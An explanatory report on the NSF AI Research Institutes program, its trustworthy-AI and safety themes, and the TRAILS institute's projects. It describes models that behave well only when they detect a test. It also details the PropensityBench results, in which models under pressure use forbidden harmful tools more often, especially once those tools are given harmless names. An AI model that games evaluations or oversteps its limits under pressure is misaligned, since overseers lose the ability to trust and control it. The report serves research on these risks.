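# The NSF National AI Research Institutes and Their Work on Trustworthy AI

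## How the program works and what it costs

The National AI Research Institutes are university-led groups in the United States that study artificial intelligence with federal money, typically about $20 million each over five years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the program and shares the cost with other federal agencies, a handful of companies and one private foundation. They have founded 29 institutes since 2020, on subjects including crop breeding, classroom software and particle physics. "Trustworthy AI" was among the subjects of the first round, and one institute, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), works only on that subject. The University of Maryland leads TRAILS.

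AI safety research here means work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse or aims that people did not intend. Whether such an institute does this research depends mostly on its projects, but also on the program's rules, because NSF decides in advance which subjects may compete, what a proposal must contain and how long the funding lasts.

Under Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, NSF is adopting the term "super intelligence". *Super Intelligence*, the agency's web page on the field, already applies the term to everything NSF has funded in AI since the early 1960s. This report uses "AI" because "super intelligence" usually has a much narrower meaning, AI that far surpasses people.

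### What an institute is

An AI institute spans several institutions but receives one award. A lead institution submits the proposal and passes money on to its partners. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), the call for proposals for the institutes that started in 2023, gives the fullest account of what NSF expects. It required each institute to have a lead scientist, a separate managing director and an outside advisory board, to train students, and to keep drawing in new partners from universities, government and industry. NSF funds groups this large because, in its view, some problems in AI need more people, from more disciplines, for longer than an ordinary research grant allows.

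Every institute must do both foundational and use-inspired research. Foundational research develops theory and methods that do not depend on any one application. Use-inspired research is also basic research, but its questions come from a practical problem. NSF gives the example of neural networks, which researchers first improved on controlled tasks such as recognizing written characters. Later work combining machine learning and linguistics produced recurrent neural networks and transformed how computers model speech and text. The agency avoids the word "applied" because it does not want to fund the use of known techniques in new settings. An institute for weather forecasting must therefore produce new AI methods as well as better forecasts, and an institute for trustworthy AI could not win an award only by auditing existing systems with existing tools.

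The award is a cooperative agreement, under which NSF stays involved after it provides the money. The institute's leaders hold a planning retreat within the first 90 days. NSF then reviews progress every year, sometimes with a visit and a panel of outside evaluators, and the next year's money depends on a satisfactory result.

### From one solicitation to 29 institutes

NSF opened the program on October 8, 2019, with the solicitation *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019). Its partners were the research arms of the Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Highway Administration, and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The solicitation named six themes on which proposed institutes had to focus: trustworthy AI, the foundations of machine learning, agriculture and food, learning with AI, the synthesis of molecules, and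 physics. NSF expected to found one to six institutes and give about eight smaller planning grants, for a total of $24 million to $124 million. But in August 2020, NSF and USDA announced seven institutes, of which NSF paid for five and USDA for two.

Congress gave the program its legal basis only after those awards, in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Act puts NSF in charge and calls for a yearly report on the institutes. The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy, summarizes the law's requirements in one of these reports, *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024). Institutes must be partnerships of public and private organizations, carry out interdisciplinary research at several universities, and develop education and an AI workforce. They must also address the ethical, societal, safety and security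 implications of AI research.

Every institute has that last duty, including the agricultural ones, but the selection rules gave it little weight. In the 2021 solicitation, NSF told reviewers to apply its two standard criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, and three more for this program: progress in foundational AI, the quality of the use-inspired research, and lasting strategic impact. Safety was not a separate criterion. NSF did require an ethics plan of at most one page, mainly about research conduct, staff training and intellectual property. It encouraged teams to connect the plan with the wider ethics of AI but did not require it. So an institute is likely to work seriously on safety if its theme requires it or its researchers want to.

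Further rounds followed at intervals of one to two years.

| Year of awards | Solicitation for new institutes | New institutes | Renewals | Founded so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | October 2019 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2021 | August 2020 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
| 2023 | October 2021 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| 2024 | August 2023 | 2 | 0 | 27 |
| 2025 (July) | August 2023 | 2 | 3 | 29 |

The 2021 round was the largest, at $220 million according to AIhub's *Eleven new NSF artificial intelligence research institutes announced* (2021). The two 2024 institutes work on astronomy, and NSF funded them with a new kind of partner, the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science. Under NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), NSF and the foundation were each to contribute up to $20 million, paying half the cost of each institute.

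In July 2025, NSF announced $100 million for five National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes and a community hub. Only two of the institutes were new: one for materials research at Cornell and one for AI assistants, called ARIA, at Brown. The Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning at the University of Texas at Austin, the Institute for Student-AI Teaming at the University of Colorado Boulder and the Molecule Maker Lab Institute at the University of Illinois dated from 2020 and were receiving second awards. The hub, at the University of California, Davis, connects the institutes with each other and with outsiders.

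This explains why official totals differ. The National Science and Technology Council reported 25 institutes in November 2024, but its list stops with the 2023 round and so omits the two astronomy institutes. Adding those and the two new institutes of 2025 brings the total to 29. AI Institutes' *NSF Invests $100M in 5 National AI Research Institutes and NSF AIVO* (2025), on the network's own website, gives the same number. This total counts every institute founded, including a few that have reached the end of their first award, not all of which have won a second.

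### How NSF selects an institute

The round that produced TRAILS had a more elaborate procedure than any earlier round. NSF posted the solicitation on October 8, 2021, with six themes and money for about seven awards. No institution could lead more than two proposals, and no scientist could be senior staff on more than one. A large university with several strong groups therefore had to choose which of them would lead proposals before it applied.

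Preliminary proposals were due on January 14, 2022. NSF had just added this stage, partly to spare teams from writing full proposals that had little chance of success. Each team described its research and its people in six pages, without a budget. NSF planned to respond by mid-February with either "encourage" or "discourage", but this was only advice, and a discouraged team could still submit a full proposal.

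Full proposals were due next, by May 13, 2022. These ran to 25 pages plus a five-year budget, a data plan, the ethics plan and other documents. A panel of outside experts judged them, with extra reviewers where a subject needed it. NSF set aside October 10 to 28 for inviting the finalists and November 28 to December 22 for their "reverse site visits". In these, the team's leaders appeared before the reviewers by video, instead of the reviewers traveling to the university.

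An NSF program officer then weighed the reviews and made a recommendation to a division director. A grants officer, the only official who can commit NSF's money, issued the agreement. NSF planned to make decisions around April 2023 and start the awards on June 1. The announcement came on May 4, according to AI Institutes' *NSF announces 7 new National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*. One award, for an institute on children's speech and language, followed a faster schedule and became public in January.

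Almost nineteen months passed between the solicitation and the announcement, a long time in this field. NSF wrote its 2021 trustworthy-AI theme more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the teams filed their full proposals six months before the release. The funding then lasts four or five years. NSF left some room to change course by requiring each team to explain how it would choose projects and how it would end those that no longer served the institute's goals. How well an institute keeps up with the technology therefore depends a good deal on its leaders.

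### What a company gets for its money

Companies first joined as funders in the second solicitation, in August 2020. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* lists Accenture, Amazon, Google and Intel. IBM supported a theme in the 2021 solicitation, and Capital One and Intel joined the 2023 one. Companies make yearly donations to NSF rather than paying institutes directly, and NSF uses the money for the themes that each company has agreed to support.

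IBM, for example, supported the theme on AI agents for cybersecurity, which led to an institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara. NSF barred the company from taking part in or observing the merit review of proposals. IBM could not join any team competing for that theme, paid or unpaid, or write a letter supporting one. Its employees and consultants could take part only if their main job was elsewhere, for instance as a professor, and only in that role. IBM could compete on other themes like anyone else.

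Once the review was over, NSF could show the company the proposals still in contention for its theme, along with the reviews (without the reviewers' names), the panel's summaries and the reports on the reverse site visits. The company could comment, and NSF promised to consider its comments, but NSF made the decision. Teams could put trade secrets in a separate document that NSF would not show to reviewers or funding partners.

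After the award, the company may offer software, data and computing, and may pay for its own researchers to work inside the institute. The institute can refuse either. The company also receives the yearly reports and may join NSF's review visits, but it has no authority over the institute's activities or spending.

The most valuable item is probably the free, worldwide, non-exclusive license that an institute must give the company to use the research's inventions and written works in its own products and services. Other companies can still negotiate for rights to those inventions, and the license does not cover anything the researchers invented before the project. The government has similar rights to patents on any invention it has paid for. NSF requires prompt publication, but researchers may hold back data and software that describe an invention until they have filed for a patent.

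These rules protect the choice of winners fairly well, but they do less to limit companies' influence earlier on, since a company's willingness to pay may affect which themes NSF can afford to offer. This concern is smaller for TRAILS than for some other institutes because no company sponsored its theme. NSF's partner was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

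### The money

A new institute receives between $16 million and $20 million over four to five years, and NSF may return a proposal outside that range unread. Universities are not allowed to promise their own money to make a proposal more attractive.

A $20 million grant is large by the standards of academic computer science, but an institute with four universities would average only $1 million per university per year over five years. That money covers salaries for professors' research time, postdoctoral researchers and students, as well as the managing director, teaching programs and travel to the network's meetings. It also covers overhead, the share that a university keeps for buildings and administration. USDA limits overhead to 30 percent of the awards it makes. At that rate, each university would have about $700,000 a year left for the work itself. The lead institution usually does more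 than its partners and the shares are unequal, but the average is roughly enough for a handful of research groups at each university, each with a few people.

The National Science and Technology Council estimates that federal spending on the whole program was $118.5 million in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, and projects $72.3 million for 2025. Much of the drop in 2024 seems to come from the timing of agencies' payments. According to the council's report, USDA paid each of the five institutes it funds $8 million in 2023, twice an award's yearly average, and planned nothing for three of them in 2024. USDA's total fell from $40 million to $8 million, which accounts for $32 million of the $49.5 million drop. Federal spending averages about $87 million a year over the three years, and an institute with $4 million a year receives a little under 5 percent of that.

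NSF says it invests more than $700 million a year in AI. The $72.3 million projected for the institutes in 2025 is about a tenth of that and includes money from other agencies.

### Renewal

The early solicitations offered five years of funding with no promise of renewal, but NSF later allowed institutes to apply for a second award. According to Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), the guidance makes renewal a new competition with outside peer review. An institute talks to its NSF program officer in its fourth year and submits its proposal with its fourth annual review, or by the end of October in its fifth year at the latest. NSF then aims to decide within six months. Reviewers may also see the evaluation reports from earlier years, so those reports could affect the decision.

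The 2026 renewal figures from Granted, which sells grant-writing software, deserve some caution because its post has at least one error: it counts the AI Institute for Advances in Optimization (AI4OPT), which started in 2021, among the first seven institutes. According to Granted, NSF renewed the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), a physics institute under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in June 2026 and raised its yearly support from $4 million to $4.98 million. That is about $24.9 million over five years, more than any solicitation has offered a new institute. Granted also says that AI4OPT, which Georgia Tech leads, received $20 million for the five years from October 1, 2026. Of that, $5.6 million goes to the University of Southern California, a partner, which is more than twice what the university had before.

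Counting IAIFI, four of the five institutes that NSF itself funded in 2020 have won a second award. The exception is AI2ES at the University of Oklahoma, which worked on trustworthy AI for weather and climate. Four out of five is a far higher rate than new applicants could expect, but five institutes are too few to predict much. An institute that began on June 1, 2023, the start date NSF had planned for TRAILS and most of the other 2023 institutes, entered its fourth year in June 2026 and would have to submit its renewal proposal by the end of October 2027.

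New teams cannot currently apply for an institute. The latest solicitation dates from August 2023, and its last proposal deadline passed in May 2024, although NSF's program page still described its three themes (astronomy, materials, and "strengthening AI") in November 2026. NSF had hoped to fund one institute in materials and at least two under "strengthening AI" in that round, but announced only two new institutes in total in July 2025. Until NSF issues another call, a research group that wants institute-scale money for work on trustworthy or safe AI has to join an existing institute.

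## What NSF means by trustworthy AI, and how it relates to AI safety

NSF described trustworthy AI in its 2019 solicitation and gave a quite different description in 2021. In 2023 it dropped the name and offered a related theme, "Strengthening AI".

### Three versions of the theme

In 2019, NSF said people should be able to trust an AI system to work reliably, explain its conclusions, protect the privacy of the people whose data trained it, and avoid socially harmful bias. NSF was most demanding about reliability, and did not consider a good score on a set of test problems sufficient. Some critical systems might need a mathematical guarantee about the worst case. If a guarantee was only probabilistic, researchers working on safety-critical systems had to state exactly what it covered. For example, an algorithm might cope with random noise in its data but fail when an attacker tampers with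 the data.

Explanations had to make sense to users and convey how confident the system was. NSF mentioned privacy methods such as federated learning, which trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. On bias, it wanted mathematical definitions of fairness and an understanding of when a system provably cannot meet them. NSF said an institute "should" study governance and ethics, but a team could otherwise concentrate on a single subfield of AI.

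The 2021 theme, under which TRAILS won its award, put much more emphasis on people. NSF's goal changed from increasing "trust" in AI, which in 2019 was meant to speed up adoption, to increasing "trustworthiness" for much the same reason. NSF now required every proposal to cover three dimensions and connect them.

"Foundations of trust and trustworthiness" was about what makes a system worth relying on. NSF said that people trust cars and electric lights because they are predictable, meet measurable standards and break down in familiar ways that someone knows how to fix. It argued that as AI becomes more complex, especially as researchers pursue general AI, the requirements for trusting it also become more complex and begin to resemble what we require of other people. We want to know that a system will act in our best interests, behave responsibly and legally, and take into account the values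 of everyone with a stake in it.

"Building trustworthy systems" covered the engineering of systems that deserve trust and that people do trust. A system had to meet its specification reliably, but NSF did not consider that sufficient. The system should also estimate its own competence in each situation, recognize when it lacks the expertise to succeed, and tell its users in time. NSF also cared about the development team's expertise, who else has a say in building the system, and how the developers test and audit their work.

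Under "ethical and societal considerations", teams had to address the values of the different groups that a single system may affect. NSF thought this required engineers to work with social scientists, and described the area as relatively underdeveloped.

NSF wanted sound measurement in all three dimensions, with help from its partner NIST. The institute was to play a major role in developing measures, benchmarks, testbeds and ways of certifying systems. It could also work with NIST on good practice for building, buying and evaluating AI.

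By 2023, NSF was writing about large models trained on massive datasets, which produced impressive results but were not always reliable. It contrasted "narrow" AI, which excels at specific tasks but can fail in surprising situations, with "strong" AI, which would learn and think as well as people do and which nobody had yet demonstrated. NSF wanted systems with the performance of the former and the adaptability of the latter. Proposals had to advance three goals:

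- **Grounding:** the system understands the concepts it works with. NSF expected this to help it cope with surprises and resist manipulation.
- **Instructibility:** the system changes its behavior appropriately when people give it explicit feedback, even if they are not experts. Researchers must be able to prove this by experiment.
- **Alignment:** what the system does fits the objective truths of its field, society's expectations and people's intentions. Each team needed a rigorous plan for evaluating this.

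NSF did not want proposals that relied mainly on larger models and more data, unless the team gave compelling reasons to expect a breakthrough. It suggested alternatives such as combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

| Subject | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | One of four main aspects | Part of building systems | Part of grounding |
| Explanation | One of four main aspects | One desired property among several | Optional, under instructibility |
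| Privacy | One of four main aspects | Named in a list of topics | Absent |
| Fairness | One of four main aspects | Named in a list of topics | Absent |
| Ethics and society | A recommended component | One of three required dimensions | Only through alignment |
| Human intentions and interests | Absent | Part of the reasoning about trust | Required, under alignment |

Over four years, NSF moved toward the concerns of alignment research but dropped much of what had made the theme useful for studying existing harms. In 2023, a team could compete without a social scientist or any work on privacy.

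### NSF's separate program on safety

In February 2023, about two months before it announced TRAILS, NSF opened a program specifically on safety. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), covered any system with a machine-learning component, from self-driving cars to general models that others build products on. Developers of a safe system must ensure that it does not behave undesirably when people use it. NSF counted obvious failures, such as crashes and wrong predictions, but also silent ones, such as reporting unjustified confidence in conditions unlike the training data or "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last of these, in which a working system is good at pursuing the wrong goal, is a common worry in alignment research.

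Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their whole system, under what conditions it would hold, and how they would check this. NSF wanted tests under realistic but pessimistic conditions and better monitoring after deployment. In some cases it also expected researchers to inspect a model's internal logic to find behavior that external testing would miss. Federal News Network quotes Michael Littman, an NSF division director, on the central problem of keeping software safe both when it is first deployed and as it continues to adapt to new data.

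The program excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of making a system more accurate in general. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which NSF had requested under trustworthy AI in 2019. NSF's idea of safety was therefore narrower in some ways than its idea of trustworthiness, but more explicit about unintended goals.

NSF planned to spend $20 million on the program over the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, about the cost of a single AI institute. It planned to make about nine awards a year, with up to $800,000 over three years for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million over four years for larger ones. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program and classed it as work on potential risks from advanced AI.

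In October 2023, NSF announced the first awards, $10.9 million for 11 projects. Most were about robots, vehicles, power systems and other autonomous machines. For example, researchers at the University of Virginia planned to search for rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, and then improve the software. Two projects dealt with generative AI. A Harvard group planned to develop mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended, in both the near and the long term. A group at UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to verify and enforce safety constraints on AI that generates sequences. So even with a safety funder as a partner, NSF mostly supported safety engineering for particular kinds of machines.

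The program has since closed. Its last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists it as archived. NSF probably made a second round of awards, because CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems, lists a project from the program that is not among the first 11. Some of the longer grants may still be running.

In 2026, NSF returned to similar problems, this time for national security. With DARPA, the US military's research agency, it announced AI Forge, a program of university-led AI research that covers interpretability (making a system's behavior and decisions understandable to people), control and resistance to attack. One aim is to lay the groundwork for keeping meaningful human control over future, more capable systems, which is closer to the current language of AI safety than anything in the institute themes.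 The partners plan to revisit the list of research problems every six months, whereas an institute's theme stays the same for the four or five years of its award.

### Trust, trustworthiness, alignment and safety

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. Trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify that reliance. Alignment is how well a system's behavior matches what people intend and value. AI safety research is defined by its purpose of preventing serious harm, and it can involve any of the other three.

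A weather model is well calibrated if, for example, it rains about 70 percent of the time when the model gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Calibration makes the model more trustworthy, but people may still distrust and ignore it. Calibration is also not enough to make a model trustworthy, because a model that gave the average local chance of rain every day would be well calibrated but nearly useless. Alignment is barely an issue here because everyone agrees on what a forecast is for.

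Whether research on this model is safety research depends on which failures the researchers want to prevent. Slightly better calibration on ordinary days would barely count, but ensuring that the model becomes less confident when it meets a hurricane unlike any in its training data would. Officials may use that forecast to decide whether to evacuate a city, and unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions is one of the silent failures that NSF named in its safety program.

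A chatbot that people believe even when it is wrong is trusted more than it deserves, so anything that increases their trust will do more harm. This complicates NSF's argument that trustworthy AI will speed up adoption, because people ought to rely on this chatbot less. In its 2021 theme, NSF partly addresses the problem by asking for systems that recognize their limits and tell users about them. The chatbot may be misaligned, for example if its training rewarded pleasing answers over true ones, or it may just lack the knowledge. The harm also depends on what it gets wrong, since a wrong drug dose could kill someone while a wrong film date is only a nuisance.

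The hardest case is a capable model that behaves well only when it detects a possible test. It could have excellent test results and its users' trust, yet be neither aligned nor trustworthy, because its behavior in tests would not predict its behavior elsewhere. Current models sometimes output text saying that they may be in a test. This does not show that they would behave worse otherwise, but it makes their good behavior in tests weaker evidence than the same behavior from a model that does not detect possible tests.

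This is a problem especially for the 2021 theme, where NSF put so much weight on benchmarks, certification and "observably acceptable behaviors". A model of this kind could satisfy all three. The 2023 alignment goal would cover such a model only if a team's evaluation plan allowed for models that recognize evaluations. The most relevant passage is in the call for the safety program, where NSF suggested looking inside models for behavior that outside testing cannot find. The case is also central to AI safety research, because the failure would appear only in real use and a more capable model could do more damage.

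### Do the themes call for safety research?

The argument that the institutes program funds AI safety research has three premises: safety research includes work on reliability, oversight and alignment; NSF asks for such work in its themes; and the institutes do it. The first two can be checked against NSF's documents and the practice of other funders. Whether the third is true depends on the institutes' projects.

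Other funders use "trustworthy AI" for work that plainly belongs to AI safety. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes a program run by Schmidt Sciences, a private funder, for research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced AI systems. One aim is to explain why these systems learn goals that fail under pressure or in long interactions, despite their developers' safety measures. Schmidt Sciences' research agenda also includes robustness in unfamiliar conditions, faulty evaluations, and how to maintain oversight despite gaps in capability.

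But the first premise is too broad if it covers all work on reliability, because then most engineering would be safety research. NSF's rule for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems sets a sensible limit by requiring that the work aim at safety, rather than produce it only as a by-product of better performance. With that limit, the premise seems right.

The second premise is harder to judge, partly because NSF is inconsistent. In the general definition of AI that opens all three solicitations, NSF lists "explainable and trustworthy AI" separately from "AI safety, security, and privacy". Yet in the 2021 theme, it names safety among the topics essential to trustworthiness. The premise therefore has to be judged by the work NSF requested, not by the label. It holds in part for the 2019 theme, because worst-case guarantees and resistance to attack are safety topics, but NSF did not ask for work on alignment.

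People concerned about human extinction have a more basic objection to the 2021 theme. They say it is about social justice and has little to do with catastrophic risk. NSF's announcement of TRAILS partly supports this view, since it emphasized ethics, human rights and marginalized communities and did not mention catastrophe.

The solicitation itself contains a reasonable reply. NSF explicitly considered general AI and said that people would want such systems to act in their best interests and respect their values, which is close to an ordinary description of alignment. NSF also asked for systems that can identify their own limits and withstand data meant to fool them, which matters for safety whether or not AI poses a risk of extinction. The objection takes a narrow view of safety, since biased medical software, for example, can seriously harm people without causing a catastrophe.

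Still, the reply shows only that NSF welcomed research on catastrophic risk. NSF brought up general AI to explain why trust is a difficult subject, but did not require anyone to study such systems. The theme does not mention AI systems that deceive their overseers or escape human control. A team could have met every requirement by working on software for hiring or lending, for example.

The premise is strongest for 2023, when NSF required alignment and responsiveness to human feedback. But NSF counted getting a field's facts right as part of "alignment", so some of that work could be about ordinary accuracy. Across the three themes, NSF asked for some safety research and allowed much more, but it left most of the choice to the researchers, which for the 2021 theme meant TRAILS.

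## TRAILS: aims, projects and findings

TRAILS has $20 million from NSF and NIST for its first five years. Maryland's partners in the institute are George Washington University (GW), Morgan State University and Cornell University. Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist at Maryland, is the director, and David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at GW, is his deputy.

The award ends on May 31, 2028, according to HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a copy of the federal award record. NSF first committed $2.25 million and had raised that to $17,190,049 by September 10, 2025. That was 86 percent of the total less than halfway through the five-year award, so NSF had already set aside much of the money for the later years.

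More than 100 researchers now take part, according to GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (2026). TRAILS's *Research* page divides their work into four strands:

- **Participatory design**, under Katie Shilton at Maryland, involves more people in creating AI systems.
- **Methods and metrics**, under Tom Goldstein at Maryland, covers algorithms and ways of measuring them.
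- **Sense-making**, under Broniatowski, studies how people interpret AI systems and how much they trust them.
- **Participatory governance**, under Susan Ariel Aaronson at GW, is about how policymakers can foster trust and involve the public.

Morgan State's researchers contribute to all four, mostly through projects on education.

### Participatory design and the case against it

In participatory design, the people who will use a system or live with its decisions help decide what it should do and how to judge it. Michael Madaio, a Google researcher, gave an example at the institute's 2026 conference. People who check AI-generated images of a country may confirm that a landmark is in the right place but miss clothing from the wrong culture or an insulting association. Madaio and his colleagues therefore held workshops in three South Asian countries, where local people helped design new measures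 of quality. The workshops eventually led to five such measures.

TRAILS claims on its GW website that "there is no trust or accountability in AI systems without participation" by diverse stakeholders. In Technical.ly's *With NSF Support, A Group of Tech and Policy Experts Team Up*, Daumé asked whether the values built into AI systems match those of the people the systems affect, which developers can hardly answer without asking those people. Participation also matters because AI may do the most harm to communities that had no part in developing it, and these communities may notice problems that developers miss. Daumé also argues that people will not trust or use AI that ignores what they care about.

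Taken literally, the claim is false, because many people trust chatbots they had no part in designing. Shilton puts the case more carefully in *What Is Participatory Design in AI?* (2026), published by UMIACS, Maryland's institute for computer research. She says that nobody can control whether people trust AI, but that developers can control whether it is trustworthy, and that participation is important for making it so.

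The strongest objection is that participation may raise trust without improving the system. A company could hold workshops and change nothing, and participants could still come to trust the product more because they felt listened to.

One of TRAILS's own studies gives this objection some support. Jan Tolsdorf, Adam Aviv, Michelle Mazurek and colleagues studied 551 open-ended chatbot conversations held by 254 people. Many participants asked trick questions and took the lack of an obvious failure as a sign of reliability. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, people rated the chatbots as more trustworthy afterward whether or not they had noticed a problem. They tended to look for blatant faults, such as political favoritism or help with crimes, and to overlook subtle bias. A professional tone, quick answers and the mere presence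 of citations also reassured them.

The participants' trust rose although nobody had improved the chatbots. But testing a finished product is a weak form of participation, because the testers cannot change it. The increase may also have come from a pleasant, helpful conversation rather than from looking for faults. The study shows that involvement and trust can rise together without any improvement to the system, but not that this usually happens when people help design one.

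TRAILS's reply is still mostly argument rather than evidence. Shilton's team has searched research papers and YouTube videos from around the world for cases of participation in AI, recording who took part and what resulted, but UMIACS's short account of the review doesn't report its findings. Madaio's workshops are better evidence because they changed what evaluators measure, but they were Google's work, and better measures help only if developers act on them. A convincing test would compare the errors or harms of two versions of one system, one designed with the people it affects and one without them.

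One newer project addresses part of the objection. Four Maryland researchers planned public competitions in which people look for faults in generative AI, partly to learn how taking part changes their trust. If trust rises as much among people who find serious faults as among those who find none, that would be a reason not to use participants' trust as a measure of success.

### Four rounds of seed grants

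TRAILS funds many of its smaller projects through seed grants, which are meant to start collaborations that can later win money elsewhere.

| Announced | Grants | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | Just over $1.5 million | Can chatbots help people stop smoking? |
| September 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | Safer self-driving vehicles |
| July 2025 | 7 | Just over $750,000 | Public competitions to find faults in AI |
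| August 2026 | 5 | Just over $515,000 | More reliable autonomous drones |

The four rounds of grants total about $3.45 million, or 17 percent of the $20 million award, so they are only part of what TRAILS does. The average grant has fallen from about $190,000 in the first round to just over $100,000 in the latest.

The first round was the most varied. Besides the smoking project and the chatbot study, UMIACS's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding* (2024) lists robots to help parents of autistic children, small robots that convey nods and other gestures between blind and sighted people, and research on how people judge machine translations. Another team set out to develop "effort-aware fairness", a law-based way to determine whether an algorithm discriminates against someone.

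*New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech* (Ventsias, 2024) reports that two second-round projects dealt with false or harmful information, one from chatbots that give health advice and the other on social media during disasters. The vehicle team planned to work with a Federal Highway Administration laboratory on algorithms that learn by trial and error and can cope with varied traffic and drivers.

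The third round included a project on the use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in disaster recovery. Its researchers planned to use data from the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires to examine how people decide to evacuate when they have information from news reports, social media, official updates and AI. Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI* also describes a follow-up to the chatbot study, in which Aviv, Tolsdorf and Mazurek are turning their earlier tools into open-source software for auditing language models. The software could help ordinary users, who they had found do not know how to test a chatbot.

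*$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition for Trustworthy AI Research* (Ventsias, 2026) describes the latest round of projects, which range from drones to a public health certificate that students help to design. The drone team plans to make vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, faster and more dependable in bad light or near unexpected obstacles, and will test them in detailed simulations. Broniatowski and Valerie Reyna of Cornell will use reports of real incidents to study how to rebuild public trust after AI fails, and whether explanations that fit people's values work better than technical detail. Their findings could help people judge a repaired system correctly, but could equally help a company regain trust it does not deserve.

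Of the 25 projects, the ones on vehicles and drones are clearly safety research, because they aim to prevent dangerous failures. About half a dozen more could also count as safety research, including the work on disasters, health advice and public fault-finding. None of the 25 is mainly about AI systems pursuing aims that people did not intend.

One grant-funded project, to adapt AI tools for teachers of music, art and physical education, led to further grants and eventually to $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton foundations for mathematics teaching. The project was in the second round of grants, although Maryland Today places it in the first. In March 2026, TRAILS also announced 11 smaller awards of up to $25,000 each for education and community work, according to GW Engineering's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026).

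### When people rely on AI

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can tell when to take an AI system's advice. They used a competitive quiz game, with 23 expert players and 16 AI agents in 24 matches. In 387 cases, players decided, without knowing what an AI agent would say, whether to let it answer. In another 1,440, they saw its suggestion and decided whether to use it.

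The mixed teams did better than people or AI alone, but players still missed 3.9 percent of opportunities by rejecting correct suggestions and went wrong 1.7 percent of the time by accepting misleading ones. When a player and an AI agent disagreed, which is when the player most needs guidance, the agent's stated confidence was close to random as a guide to which of them was right. In its 2021 theme, NSF had asked for systems that recognize their own limits, which these agents did poorly.

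This research concerns trust more than safety, since losing a quiz match harms nobody. The same weakness would matter more when people have to check an AI system's work in medicine or security. But the players were experts in a game with clear answers, while people in those jobs may face harder questions and discover their mistakes much later, if at all.

A medical study presented at the 2026 conference by Nirmal Ravi of Atri Consulting and Robert Pless of GW shows how misleading an evaluation can be. Health workers in two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, drafted care plans and received feedback from a language model. The feedback changed their diagnoses, tests and prescriptions, and it looked good to reviewers who judged it from the patients' charts. But according to the conference program from TRAILS (2026), it did not significantly improve diagnoses or treatment decisions when researchers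 compared them with on-site doctors' assessments and laboratory results. This study is closer to safety research than the quiz study is, because a clinic that relied on chart reviews could adopt a tool that does not help its patients.

### What models do under pressure

The clearest example of safety research by a TRAILS member is PropensityBench, a test of whether language models will use dangerous tools. Furong Huang of the University of Maryland, one of the institute's core faculty, co-led it with researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. TRAILS publicizes the work but may not have funded it.

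*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model would do if it had the means to cause harm, whereas most tests of dangerous AI measure what a model can do. Each scenario gives a model a task and two simulated tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions name the harmful tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would cause. The safe tool always fails, with an error message that attributes the failure to the underlying software. The model can then keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

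If the model does not use the forbidden tool, the researchers send up to 12 messages that put it under increasing pressure. The six kinds of pressure include deadlines, financial losses and threats to replace the model. Early messages come from automated systems and later ones from senior executives. The model has up to 12 turns to act at each stage. The benchmark combines 979 scenarios with each kind of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and "self-proliferation", which includes a model copying itself or acquiring resources without permission.

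The researchers tested 12 models and counted a failure if a model used the forbidden tool even once. They then repeated the tests with a harmless-sounding name for the tool but the same function and warnings.

| Model | Failures without pressure | Failures with pressure | With pressure and a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
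| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The effect of a tool's name is probably the most important result. In one scenario, the researchers changed the name from "force privilege escalation for log access" to "enable direct log access mode". A model that avoids a tool mainly because its name sounds dangerous will be unreliable in real software, where dangerous functions often have dull names. The failures were not due to ignorance of the rules, since the models correctly said the tool was forbidden more than 99 percent of the time when asked.

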